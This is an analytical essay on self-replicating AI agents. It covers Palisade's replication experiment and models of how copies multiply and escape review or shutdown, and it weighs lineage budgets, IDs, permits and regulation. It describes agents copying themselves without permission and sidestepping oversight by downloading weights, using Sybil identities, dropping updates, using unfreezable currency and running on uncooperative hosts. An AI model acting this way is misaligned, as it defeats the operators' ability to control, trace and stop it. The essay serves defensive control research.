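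Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes security and AI specialists who saw the experiment as a new version of a familiar problem. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence compared it to automated hacking rather than "machine life". Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the system "a worm with a planner attached", though he considered the speed of improvement new.

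The targets may have been unrealistically easy to attack. Each had a single, easily exploited weakness, no defences such as intrusion detection, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. Air and colleagues acknowledge this and add that real agents would first have to find vulnerable machines with suitable graphics processors. They think this is probably the main obstacle, but they didn't test it. Palisade's public simulator omits it by assuming an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulator produces 13,000 copies of an Opus-based agent in twelve hours, which the researchers describe as an upper limit.

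Copying such large files would probably attract attention on an ordinary office network, but an office computer without powerful graphics processors couldn't run the model anyway. Copying would stand out less on servers that can run the model, where, as Air and colleagues point out, people move large models all the time. Without any suggestion from the researchers, some agents also avoided the transfer from the parent by downloading the same weights from Hugging Face, which would look even more ordinary.

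Watkins considers criminals who use AI agents a more immediate danger than models that spread on their own. The researchers also treat deliberate release by people as one of their two main concerns. If deliberate misuse is the more likely danger, it matters less that the agents in the experiment were following explicit instructions, because a criminal would also give explicit instructions.

The doubts about weak targets also don't apply to an agent that rents its computers. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single processor that rents for about $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. An agent with that much money doesn't have to break in and only needs to install the model. Opus 4.6 did this installation in 29 of the 35 runs in which it controlled the target. The hosting company could end the rental, but it would first need a reason to suspect a paying customer.

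## Why many copies are harder to contain than one

A hosting company that finds a copied agent can shut down the machine it runs on, but copies on other machines keep running. If those copies also copy themselves, limits and reviews that worked for one agent can fail within days.

### How quickly the numbers grow

Suppose every instance copies itself once every 12 hours and none stops. One instance becomes 4 in a day and 1,024 in five days. If each instance may edit itself up to 240 times a day, the combined limit rises from 240 edits a day to 245,760.

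People who review the edits soon fall behind. Let N be the number of instances, r the number of edits each makes in a day, and c the number of edits the reviewers can read in a day. Once Nr is larger than c, the share that nobody reads is

1 − c/(Nr)

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each edit can read 96 in an eight-hour day, so a team of ten can read 960. If every instance makes its full 240 edits, the unread share grows as follows:

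| Time since the start | Instances | Edits a day | Share nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 1 | 240 | 0% |
| 1 day | 4 | 960 | 0% |
| 2 days | 16 | 3,840 | 75% |
| 3 days | 64 | 15,360 | 94% |
| 5 days | 1,024 | 245,760 | 99.6% |

Hiring ten more reviewers would delay this by only 12 hours, because the number of instances doubles in that time.

The formula treats every edit as different. If a thousand copies make the same edit, a program can group the identical ones by their hashes, and a reviewer has to read only one. Reading a random sample can also catch common faults. If 1% of the edits on the fifth day weakened a safeguard, the 960 edits the team reads would include about ten of them. But if there were only one harmful edit, the team would have a 0.4% chance of reading it.

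Even with a limit on how many children each agent may have, the population can still grow quickly. If each agent has three children, the first agent has 9 grandchildren and 729 descendants in the sixth generation, for a total of 1,093 instances across all generations, including the first agent. Growth stops only if agents have an average of no more than one child each.

The same threshold applies when agents need approval to start others. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) simulated a harness that approved such requests at random. When each agent made eight requests, the threshold was an approval rate of one in eight, or 12.5%. At 11.3%, none of the simulated populations reached 100,000 agents, while at 13.8%, 21% did. At 37.5%, when the harness refused an average of five in eight requests, 97% did. When agents had an average of three children, the populations that reached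 100,000 took a median of 11 generations. The simulation contained no actual AI agents, and a reviewer who considers the purpose of each request may do better than random approval.

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) counts only the child agents that inherit their parent's authority to act. An agent that starts 20 helpers in a sandbox but gives authority to an average of one in 40 has an average of 0.5 such children, which is below the threshold of one. Above that threshold, the line of agents with authority may never end. If it never ends, even a tiny chance of disaster per agent eventually leads to a disaster, so the total risk is at least the chance that the line continues forever.

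The effect is still considerable in a real, finite population. If each instance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious mistake on a given day, and the mistakes are independent, 1,024 instances have about a 10% chance of making at least one that day.

### The chance that a lineage dies out

Copies also stop running, for example because they crash, run out of money or lose their machine. The birth–death model describes the balance between copying and stopping. In this model, each instance copies itself an average of b times a day and stops at a rate of d per day.

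Let q be the chance that a lineage starting from one instance eventually dies out. With probability d/(b + d), the instance stops before it makes a copy, and the lineage ends. Otherwise there are two instances, and both of their lineages have to die out, which has a probability of q². This gives

q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d)

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b. If b is no larger than d, the lineage is certain to die out. If b is larger, the chance that it dies out is d/b starting from one instance and (d/b)ⁿ starting from n instances.

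With b = 2 and d = 1, a single instance and its copies have a 50% chance of dying out. The chance is 25% starting from two instances, 3% from five and about 0.1% from ten. In this model, lineages that survive reach an average of ten instances in less than two days, so an operator who waits that long can no longer expect the problem to end by chance. Stopping nine of the ten would bring the chance of dying out back to 50%, even if the operator never found the last one.

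Acting early also shortens the clean-up. Suppose responders raise d from 1 to 3, so that the lineage is certain to die out. The average number of instances then falls by about 63% a day, taking a little over two days to go from ten to one and about a week to go from 1,000 to one.

The formula comes from work on living populations. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) presents the version for epidemics, in which b/d is the average number of people one patient infects. During the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, researchers used this version to estimate the chance that the virus would keep spreading if it reached Nigeria.

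### Where the model fails

The model assumes that there are always enough new hosts. Agents need machines, money and sometimes customers, and b falls as these become scarce. Scarcity matters least at the beginning. As *Predicting Rift Valley Fever Inter-epidemic Activities and Outbreak Patterns* explains for disease, chance extinction happens soon after an infection arrives, when few individuals are infected and there are plenty of others to infect.

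The rates also change. If a team can shut down 50 instances a day, d is 1 when 50 are running but 0.1 when 500 are. A growing lineage can therefore become harder to stop than the formula suggests. But a large outbreak may prompt hosting companies to search for copies, which would raise d.

Switching between two rules can let agents multiply even if each rule would stop them on its own. Suppose each agent runs for one day at one of two hosting companies, East or West, and can leave two successors. If a rule allows copying only from East to West, 10 agents at East would leave 20 at West, which would stop without successors. The opposite rule also ends the lineage if it stays in force. But if the operator alternates between the two rules every day, 10 agents become 20, then 40, then 80. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) uses a similar mathematical example to show why testing each rule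 separately isn't enough.

Finally, the model assumes that lineages don't affect each other. Cadotte proves that two lineages that would each shrink alone can grow exponentially together. Suppose 100 agents are good at earning money and 100 are good at setting up servers. Alone, each group leaves 80 successors. If each also helps the other leave 40 more, both grow to 120.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that when agents collaborate, their population takes off only above a threshold size. If so, very small groups are more likely to die out than the formula suggests, and groups above the threshold are less likely to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared messages and files, but OpenAI had launched all of them, so the attack is evidence that agents cooperate but not that they multiply by copying themselves.

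A lineage can also survive while staying small enough to handle. Thompson and colleagues recommend deciding in advance whether to measure an outbreak by the number of people ill at once, the total who become ill, or its duration. In 1665–1666, plague killed most of the 350 people in the English village of Eyam, but models suggest that only about 30 were ever ill at the same time. Similarly, if 30 agents each run for a day and start one successor before stopping, and every successor does the same, a count on any one day would show only 30 agents, although nearly 11,000 would run over a year.

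### Palisade's simulator

In Palisade's simulator, an Opus-based agent grew to 13,000 copies in 12 hours, assuming the copies never ran out of hosts. According to The Decoder, the simulator uses the replication times and success rates measured in Palisade's experiment and lets each copy make more copies. Palisade calls the result an upper limit because real targets would be harder to find and attack.

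A rough reconstruction gives nearly the same number. Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If every instance tries every 45 minutes, there are 16 rounds in 12 hours. With Opus's success rate of 81%, the number of instances multiplies by 1.81 each round, and 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,300.

The match suggests that the simulator gives every copy the same success rate as Opus. But in the experiment, the copies ran Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in 19% of the runs it didn't refuse. If the original Opus agent kept its 81% success rate while its copies succeeded 19% of the time, the same calculation would give about 66 instances instead of 13,000. Having to find real targets would probably reduce the number further.

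Hardware would also limit the spread. Each copy of Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100 graphics processors, so 13,000 copies would need 26,000 processors. Renting them at the prices Air and colleagues give would cost between $65,000 and $104,000 an hour. Another 12 hours of the same growth would require 169 million machines, so the growth would have to slow well before then.

The simulated total is for the agents Palisade tested, and better agents could be faster. Many attempts can also make up for a low success rate. If each attempt succeeds 6% of the time, as in the third step of Palisade's chain, 50 independent attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a study of a worm agent whose many replicas made up for the fragility of individual attempts.

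### Faults that every copy inherits

A copy usually starts with its parent's faults. If an agent raises its spending limit from $50 to $500 a day before it copies itself, 1,024 instances with that limit could together spend $512,000 a day. Researchers observed inheritance in Palisade's chain across four countries, where each agent passed on its weights, harness and prompt. The idea that a harmful self-modification would spread the same way is an inference from this and from ordinary software, where every installation of a program has the same bugs.

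Identical copies are also likely to fail in the same situation. A thousand copies of one agent could all misread an ambiguous invoice and pay the wrong amount, whereas different agents might make different mistakes and some would probably get it right. An attacker who finds a message that deceives one copy can send it to the rest.

Harmful instructions can also spread between existing agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Morris II, a worm that Cohen and colleagues demonstrated. The worm places instructions in a memory that several agents share, and when another agent retrieves them, it passes them on. This doesn't require new agents, so a limit on copying agents wouldn't stop the worm.

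When copies share a fault, the same repair should work on all of them. But repairing the parent doesn't repair its children, and the operator may not be able to reach every copy. Suppose a repair reaches 90% of 1,024 faulty instances. If the remaining 102 double every 12 hours, they can grow back to 1,024 in about 40 hours. Reaching 99% would delay this by another 40 hours.

The instances that a repair misses may also differ from the others. An agent that has switched off automatic updates will miss every repair sent that way, and copies it makes may inherit the setting. Cadotte compares this to antibiotics, which can kill most of an infection and leave resistant bacteria to cause the next one. Resistance in bacteria is well established, but Cadotte argues by analogy that the same could happen with agents.

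### More hosts, owners and countries

An operator with one agent usually knows where it runs and which account pays for it. If a copy makes further copies, someone may have to find each machine, identify the hosting company and persuade it to act. According to The Decoder, Palisade found that the agent could move to another country as easily as to a machine in the same region, and warned of a "jurisdictional nightmare" for anyone trying to shut it down.

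The experiment supports the observation about borders, but it didn't test a shutdown. Ordinary malware offers better evidence about enforcement. In 2021, agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests in a joint operation against the Emotet malware, but it was spreading again within a year.

Even finding the copies can be difficult. In Palisade's runs, agents used four methods to obtain the model's weights, and the copies had different folder names, startup scripts and configuration formats. A search for the exact files of one copy could miss another. Air and colleagues cite a median from the security firm Mandiant of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. If every instance made one copy of itself every 12 hours and there were enough hosts, one instance would become more than a million in that time.

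Responsibility also becomes harder to establish. Suppose a person in Spain starts an agent, which starts a child agent in Finland, which starts a grandchild in India that sends fraudulent invoices. The person never saw the grandchild's prompt, because an agent wrote it. The hosting company rented a machine to a paying customer, and the model's provider answered requests from an account with no obvious connection to Spain. A court might still hold the person responsible, but only after someone had traced the grandchild back to them.

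This problem is so far only an argument. The Hugging Face attack doesn't test it, because those agents clearly had an owner.

The Automaton's design could make tracing easier, because a parent's payments to its child are visible on a public blockchain. An investigator who knew the first agent's wallet could look for the wallets it had funded and then repeat the search for each child. This would work only if the agents paid each other directly. Tracing a grandchild also wouldn't settle who has the right to audit it, because Conway Research promises that right to the human creator and the grandchild was created by another agent.

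### Selection among copies

The fake reviewer in the earlier example could pay for more copies because its harmful work earned more. A harmful trait can also spread unintentionally when the agents that have it share some other advantage.

Suppose there is enough computing power to run 1,000 agents. At first, ten of them have a note in their memory about where to rent cheap servers, and the other 990 don't. In each round, an agent with the note makes three copies of itself and an agent without it makes two, and 1,000 of the new copies are chosen at random to keep running. Suppose also that the agents with the note happen to be more careless about permission, and make 5% of their copies without permission, compared with 0.1% for the others.

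| Round | Share of agents with the note | Average rate of unauthorised copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 7% | 0.45% |
| 10 | 37% | 1.9% |
| 15 | 82% | 4.1% |

These are expected values, and by chance the note could disappear early. If an evaluator had certified that the average rate would stay below 1%, the certificate would become wrong in the eighth round, even though every agent would still be behaving exactly as it did during the evaluation. Cadotte proves that selection can make a population exceed its limit in this way.

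TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports a warning from a study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that attempts to control copying may favour agents that avoid control. If an operator stops every agent that reports its copies, agents that don't report theirs will leave more descendants. The operator could reduce this effect by looking for copies without relying on the agents' reports.

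Researchers have observed selection among simple self-copying programs. According to *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), programs in the Tierra and Avida systems evolved parasitism and cooperation when computing resources were scarce. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes programs that needed to solve tasks together to get energy, and that ended up with strategies that didn't destroy each other. Selection can therefore favour cooperation as well as harm, depending on what helps a program copy itself. These programs were far simpler than AI agents and lived in closed environments.

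The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that AI agents can inherit changes and that some variants can leave more descendants than others. But its researchers wrote the rule that selected the parents. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, whose study TechRadar covers, would call this a "breeder" scenario. According to the study's abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, people in a breeder scenario set the criteria and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario selection arises from an open environment.

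The difference matters because breeders can select for obedience. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will decide, at least initially, which AI systems receive computing power. If customers drop agents that ignore instructions, those agents leave fewer descendants. The Automaton is closer to the ecosystem scenario, because an agent that earns enough can pay for copies without anyone's approval.

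How soon such an ecosystem could arise is disputed. In a commentary, the philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought the study overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that deployed agents are already evolving.

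Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test of when a system can evolve. Cadotte suggests that the evidence would need to show that inherited differences between agents affect which lineages leave descendants. For the Automaton, researchers could compare the files of parents and children and record which of them had children of their own. A rising number of agents would not be enough, because people could be starting more of them.

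### What the copies still have in common

Many agents can still be shut down after they copy themselves, because the copies depend on the same services. If 1,024 copies use one account with a model provider, the provider can cut them all off by cancelling one key. A hosting company can also cut them off if they all run on its machines, and so can a payment service if they all need it to pay their bills. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes a warning that soon nobody would be able to shut down a rogue AI, which is too pessimistic for these agents.

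Dependence on a single provider makes a lineage much more likely to die out than the birth–death model suggests. In that model, ten instances had about a 0.1% chance of dying out. If their only provider also has a 30% chance of finding and blocking them all, the lineage has at least a 30% chance of ending, whether it has ten instances or 1,000. OpenAI was in this position with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because it could stop them all at once by ending the evaluation.

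The provider still has to recognise the copies. If each has its own account, they may look like unrelated customers, and a broad block could cut off legitimate users. If the copies' prompts share a distinctive phrase, the provider could search for it, but the search would miss any copy that had rewritten the phrase.

Agents can also reduce their dependence on any one company by switching to another provider's model or running their own. Air and colleagues found that most successful copies in their experiment depended only on the machine they ran on after the transfer. The most capable models are the hardest to run this way. In Live Science, Jeff Watkins of NorthStar Intelligence argues that a model as powerful as Mythos can't feasibly self-replicate currently because it needs too much computing power.

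The history of computer viruses and worms is somewhat reassuring as well. A comment on Maarten Boudry's blog describes them as a natural experiment that has run since the 1980s. They have had billions of machines to attack, and some change their own code to avoid detection, but they haven't taken over the internet. The comparison is fair, though people have spent heavily on defences over that time. Worms such as Code-Red have also spread very widely within hours, though without gaining lasting control. And most worms can't plan a new attack or earn money to rent a server.

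Unprofitable copies may also run out of money and stop without anyone intervening. If most of the copies they make do the same, each lineage is likely to end. But the number of unwanted copies can still grow if other agents keep producing them.

Suppose 1,000 authorised agents accidentally start ten stray copies a day. Each stray runs for one day and leaves an average of 0.5 successors, so every stray lineage eventually dies out. But new strays replace those that stop, and their number settles at about 20. If the authorised population grows to 100,000 and starts strays at the same rate per agent, the number settles at about 2,000. Cadotte shows that the number of strays can increase without limit if the authorised population keeps expanding. An operator who followed only one stray would see its lineage end and might conclude that the strays would disappear without intervention.

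## Limits on a whole family of copies

If each instance has its own limit, the total can rise with every copy, so an operator may want to limit the whole lineage instead. Someone outside the lineage then has to keep count and recognise each new copy as a member. There are several ways to do this, which depend to different degrees on the host (the company or person whose machine runs the copy).

| Measure | Who issues it | Who enforces it | If the host doesn't cooperate |
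|---|---|---|---|
| One shared budget | The operator | An approval gate for edits, the model's provider for calls | Edits there go uncounted, but calls to the provider still count |
| Permission to copy | The operator or another outside party | The host or the provider | The child starts, but the provider can refuse to serve it |
| Permissions that only shrink | The service that grants access | The same service | The limits still hold at that service |
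| A permit that expires | The operator or another outside party | The provider or the host | The child can lose its model but keeps its machine |
| Cut-off | Nobody, since it needs no permit | The provider, host or payment issuer | The other companies can still act |

### One budget for all descendants

Suppose an operator lets an agent edit itself 240 times a day, and each child's edits must come out of its parent's share. The agent starts three children, gives each 60 edits and keeps 60. One child then starts two of its own, gives each 20 and keeps 20.

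| Agents | At the start | After the first agent copies itself | After one child copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 240 | 60 | 60 |
| First child | – | 60 | 20 |
| Other two children together | – | 120 | 120 |
| Two grandchildren together | – | – | 40 |
| Total | 240 | 240 | 240 |

If an agent has a share s, keeps k and gives its children g₁, g₂ and so on, the rule is

k + g₁ + g₂ + … ≤ s

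If an agent and all its descendants share a budget of 240 edits a day, starting a child moves part of the parent's budget to the child, so the total never exceeds 240. Three reviewers who spend five minutes on each edit can read them all. If each agent had its own limit of 240, 1,024 copies could make 245,760 edits a day.

The drawback is that shares become very small. If 1,024 agents split the budget equally, each can make about one edit every four days, so an agent that needs an urgent repair may have to wait. The operator could reserve some edits for repairs and return a child's share to its parent when the child stops.

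The operator has to store the balances where no agent can write. If each agent kept its balance in a file, an agent with 60 edits could copy that file when it copied itself, and both copies would have 60 edits. An approval gate is a good place to keep the balances, because it already decides which edits take effect.

A child agent on a host that bypasses the gate can edit its own files any number of times. A budget for model calls is easier to enforce because the provider counts the calls on its own computers, wherever the agent runs.

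Either budget fails if a child can register as a new first agent, because the child would then receive its own 240 edits and its children could do the same.

### Linking an agent to its parent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance an ID. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information about the instance, such as its past incidents, the instance that created it and any instances it has created.

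In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts several sub-agents, some with other AI companies, and the telephone service records each sub-agent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from these IDs back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that police might be able to do this without IDs by tracing internet addresses, so in this case the IDs may only save time.

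A budget shared by a family of copies requires a link between each copy's ID and its parent's. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) gives every copied agent its own ID because the copy will come to differ from its parent. Separate IDs help investigators tell the two apart, but without a link between them, the program that keeps the budget can't determine whose share to reduce.

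A company that runs models could record some links automatically, for example when a user continues an earlier conversation in two different directions. But as Chan and colleagues point out, the user can avoid the link by copying the old conversation into a new one. An agent could do the same with its identity files. The company could search for similar inputs from the same user, but the researchers consider this invasive and perhaps justified only when the stakes are high. This search would also miss a copy that used a different account.

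People can misuse genuine IDs too. Someone might attach another agent's ID to their own agent, or lend an ID to an agent that couldn't get one. Technical checks can make the first harder, and Chan and colleagues suggest people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. But someone could use an ID to buy something and then pass the purchase on, as adults sometimes buy alcohol for minors. The researchers consider this difficult to prevent.

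*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses linking agents to a person or company that can be held responsible for them, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name of that person or company private and reveal it only when necessary, for instance in a legal case.

This would make a shared budget much harder to escape. An agent can create a thousand identifiers, but one budget can cover them all if they lead to the same owner. It would also reduce anonymity, and the researchers warn that this could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowing.

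### What the Automaton's registration proves

According to Conway Research, each Automaton registers its identity under ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, and uses its wallet as that identity. Each child has its own wallet and therefore its own identity, so no person has to set up an account for it.

The draft standard *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) describes a public registry of agents. An agent submits a blockchain address and an internet domain, and the registry assigns the agent the next number. Only the holder of the address's private key can create or change the entry. The domain should host a description of the agent, but users have to check for themselves that the domain belongs to the registered agent.

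The draft's registration has no field for a parent agent. According to the Automaton's README, "Lineage is tracked", but an agent could start a child without recording it unless the program protects the tracking code.

A valid signature shows that the signer has the key that controls the entry, but not that the agent behaves well or is otherwise still the same agent. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that an agent's language model isn't part of its signature. The agent could therefore switch to a model that behaves quite differently, or delete its spending check, and keep its identity.

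Ethereum's *ERC-8004* makes each agent's identity a token that its owner can transfer, so someone could buy an identity with a good reputation and use it for a different agent.

The draft by De Rossi and colleagues also includes a registry for feedback and one for independent checks of an agent's work. Both provide evidence of the agent's conduct, which a key can't. But an agent authorises a customer to leave feedback when it accepts their task, so people who receive its spam without having hired it can't use the feedback registry to rate it.

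Keys are also a poor way to count agents, because several copies can share one key and a single agent can create many. A computer can generate a key in a fraction of a second, and registering it costs little more than a transaction fee. Using many false identities to gain an advantage is called a Sybil attack. Chan and colleagues cite someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it.

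*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favors identifiers that agents can generate without a central provider, so that an agent keeps its identity if a company shuts down or withdraws the agent's account. But this also means that nobody can refuse an agent another identifier, however many it already has.

An operator can let agents register new identifiers freely and still keep a limit by giving new identifiers no budget. A child that registered again would start with zero edits and would need either a transfer from an agent with edits left or a person's approval. Chan and colleagues recommend a milder rule for online services, which would still admit agents without IDs but could limit how fast they make requests. If each unidentified agent got ten requests an hour, 1,024 copies would get 10,240. A single allowance shared by all unidentified agents would prevent this, but one busy lineage could use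 it up and leave nothing for honest newcomers.

### Permission to copy

An operator can limit the number of agents directly by requiring permission for each copy. The parent sends a request that describes the child's task, code and host. If the operator approves, a program the parent can't change signs a permit for the child's key. The host checks this permit before it starts the child, or the model's provider checks it before answering the child's first request.

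The permit has to name one key and work for only one instance, or the parent could use it for ten children. If the operator also allows no more than 20 valid permits at a time, the agents can't start a 21st instance until one of the 20 has stopped. This cap limits the population even if the reviewer approves nearly every request.

On a host that ignores permits, the child can start anyway, but it still needs a model. A provider that requires permits can refuse to serve the child if it recognises that a new agent is making the requests, but recognising this is often difficult. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who combines two instances run by a company into a third system on the user's own machine. The company sees only the original two. A child that uses its parent's key and permit would be hard to notice for a similar reason, though it would have to share the parent's budget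 for calls.

### Permissions that can only shrink

A permitted child could still do harm if its parent gave it more access than the parent had. The operator can prevent this with a rule that a child may receive any of its parent's permissions but no others. If P stands for a set of permissions, the rule is

P(child) ⊆ P(parent)

Suppose a shop's agent may read orders and make refunds of up to $50 each. It can start a child that may make refunds of up to $20 each but may not read orders. That child can't allow its own child to read orders or refund $30.

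The shop's refund service can enforce this with the kind of hash function that protects an audit log. It starts with a secret key K and calculates a code for the parent:

h₀ = H(K, "refunds up to $50")

To restrict its child, the parent calculates a second code:

h₁ = H(h₀, "refunds up to $20")

The parent gives the child the two written conditions and h₁, but keeps h₀. When the child requests a refund, the service uses K to recalculate h₁ and applies the stricter condition. The child can add a third condition in the same way. It can't remove the second, because it would need h₀ and can't calculate h₀ from h₁. Programmers call access tokens of this kind macaroons.

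The refund service checks these limits, so they hold even if the child's host ignores them. But they don't restrict what the child does on its own machine or with a password it obtains elsewhere.

The rule also doesn't limit total refunds. A parent that starts 100 children could have each of them refund $20, for a total of $2,000. The service therefore also needs a shared budget, which it could enforce by adding up all refunds made with codes that began with h₀.

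Operators would have to combine different systems to apply a limit on a whole family of copies everywhere. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no technical standard covers the whole process of delegating authority to agents. Many websites use OAuth access tokens, but Chan and colleagues explain that each token works with one service and can't link a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it.

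### Permits that expire

A forgotten copy can keep its permissions for years unless they expire. A running permit lets an agent operate for a set period, such as 24 hours, after which the permit must be renewed. The provider checks the permit against its own clock at each call, because an agent with administrator rights could set back the clock on its machine.

The issuer can stop a lineage by not renewing its permits. This works even for copies that nobody has found, whereas cancelling permits individually requires a complete list. The delay depends on how long each permit lasts. If ten agents have permits with up to 24 hours left and each child needs its own permit, there will be no more than ten agents until the last permit expires. But if children can use their parents' permits and the number of agents doubles every 12 hours, there could be 40 by then.

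Shorter permits reduce the delay but take more work to renew. With one-hour permits, 1,024 agents need 24,576 renewals a day, so a program would have to issue them. If it renewed every permit automatically, the agents could still run indefinitely without anyone deciding that they should. A breakdown at the issuer would also stop every legitimate agent within an hour.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, call for "recurrent authorization" of advanced models. They point out that Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview only during monitored use, after an initial review. Their argument is about models, but it applies at least as strongly to an agent that edits itself, because the approved version may no longer exist.

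The Automaton's credits also run out unless someone renews them. But the agent can renew them itself if it has money, so it can keep running even if no person still wants it to.

### Cutting off a lineage

A company that supplies an agent with its model, machine or money can withdraw that service without any permit system. It can easily cut off all the copies if they share one account. If they have separate accounts, IDs could help. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that malfunctions and disrupts several websites. Each website can block the agent's access key, but the agent can still use other websites. If the websites know the agent's ID, they can report it to the company that runs it, which can shut it down. The company could also find and stop the agent's descendants if the ID were linked to them, but it might ignore the reports.

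Online services could provide a separate connection for agents, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If a worm spread from agent to agent, a service could close this channel while people continued to use the ordinary website. Harmless agents would also lose access to the channel. Agents that can use the ordinary website may not need the channel, so Chan and colleagues suggest giving them a reason to use it, such as higher rate limits.

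The issuer of a digital currency may be able to freeze an agent's funds wherever the agent runs. The Automaton holds USDC, and Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the coins at a particular address. But each child has its own wallet, so Circle would have to identify every one. The agents could also exchange their USDC beforehand for a currency with no issuer to freeze it, such as Ethereum's ether.

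### Declared red lines

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that AI systems must not have the ability to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly give their "approval and assistance". This red line covers both exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities".

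The wording rules out the ability to copy, not only unapproved copying. Read literally, it also requires a person to both approve a copy and help make it. The Automaton's design conflicts with this because it lets an agent start child agents and edit its code without a person's help. Its developers could argue that the creator approved all of this by starting the first agent, but the human assistance would still be missing.

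The statement has no legal force. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically when the scientists presented it. A later statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, adds that developers of the most advanced systems must show national authorities that their systems won't cross such lines.

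The Beijing statement also calls on governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. Registration would help governments track powerful models, but a thousand agents can use the same registered model, so it wouldn't show how many copies of an agent exist.

The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behaviour a red line should forbid. This rule is weaker than the one from Beijing, because it permits authorised copies and doesn't require that systems be unable to make unauthorised ones. Developers' own policies have become less strict on this point. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists autonomous replication among the capabilities for which developers had set thresholds in August 2024, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since given it less weight.

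### The EU's rules

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists "capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" among the possible sources of serious risk. It also names self-replication as one way people could lose control of a model. The code doesn't prohibit self-replication, but companies that sign it must assess the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, reduce it before going ahead with the model.

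The code gives ways to identify models as one example of a technique that could make interactions between agents safer. It doesn't require IDs for instances, shared budgets or permission to copy.

The code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its chairs describe the code as voluntary and assume that the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies. Anthropic is one such provider, but Conway Research, which builds a harness around other companies' models, probably isn't. A provider should still consider what software people might build around its model, so Anthropic may have to take harnesses like the Automaton into account.

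Companies that don't follow the code must meet the underlying legal duties in the EU's AI Act another way. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The AI Act also includes duties to keep logs, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. As of 20 November 2026, The Legal 500 gives these dates:

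- 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain areas, such as recruitment, credit checks and critical infrastructure;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

These dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the technical standards are late. An agent that screens job applicants might have to keep logs from December 2027, while one that sells translations probably wouldn't.

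A high-risk system in use before the cutoff date falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The rule seems written for systems whose developers decide when to change the design. It is unclear whether an agent rewriting its own main loop in 2028 would count as such a change, and the company responsible might not notice it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Someone who receives this notice still doesn't know which agent it is or who started it. Chan and colleagues suggest that such notices could include an identifier.

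It can also be unclear who is liable for what a descendant does. *AI Identity* finds that no country has set up a liability framework for autonomous agents and that the United States has no federal law on AI identity. Courts would have to rely on ordinary laws, such as those on fraud or negligence.

### Hosts that ignore the scheme

None of these measures can reliably stop a copy that runs an open-weight model on a host that ignores them. The copy doesn't need a provider to answer its requests, so it can keep running after its permit expires. It can also edit its files without using the lineage's budget and start children without permission. If it pays in a currency that nobody can freeze, or uses a hacked machine, a payment company can't stop it either.

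The EU code doesn't fill this gap. Signatories have to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them, and they don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. Both exceptions are reasonable, since there is little point in guarding weights when anyone can download the same or better ones. But an agent that runs on an open model doesn't need to steal weights to copy itself.

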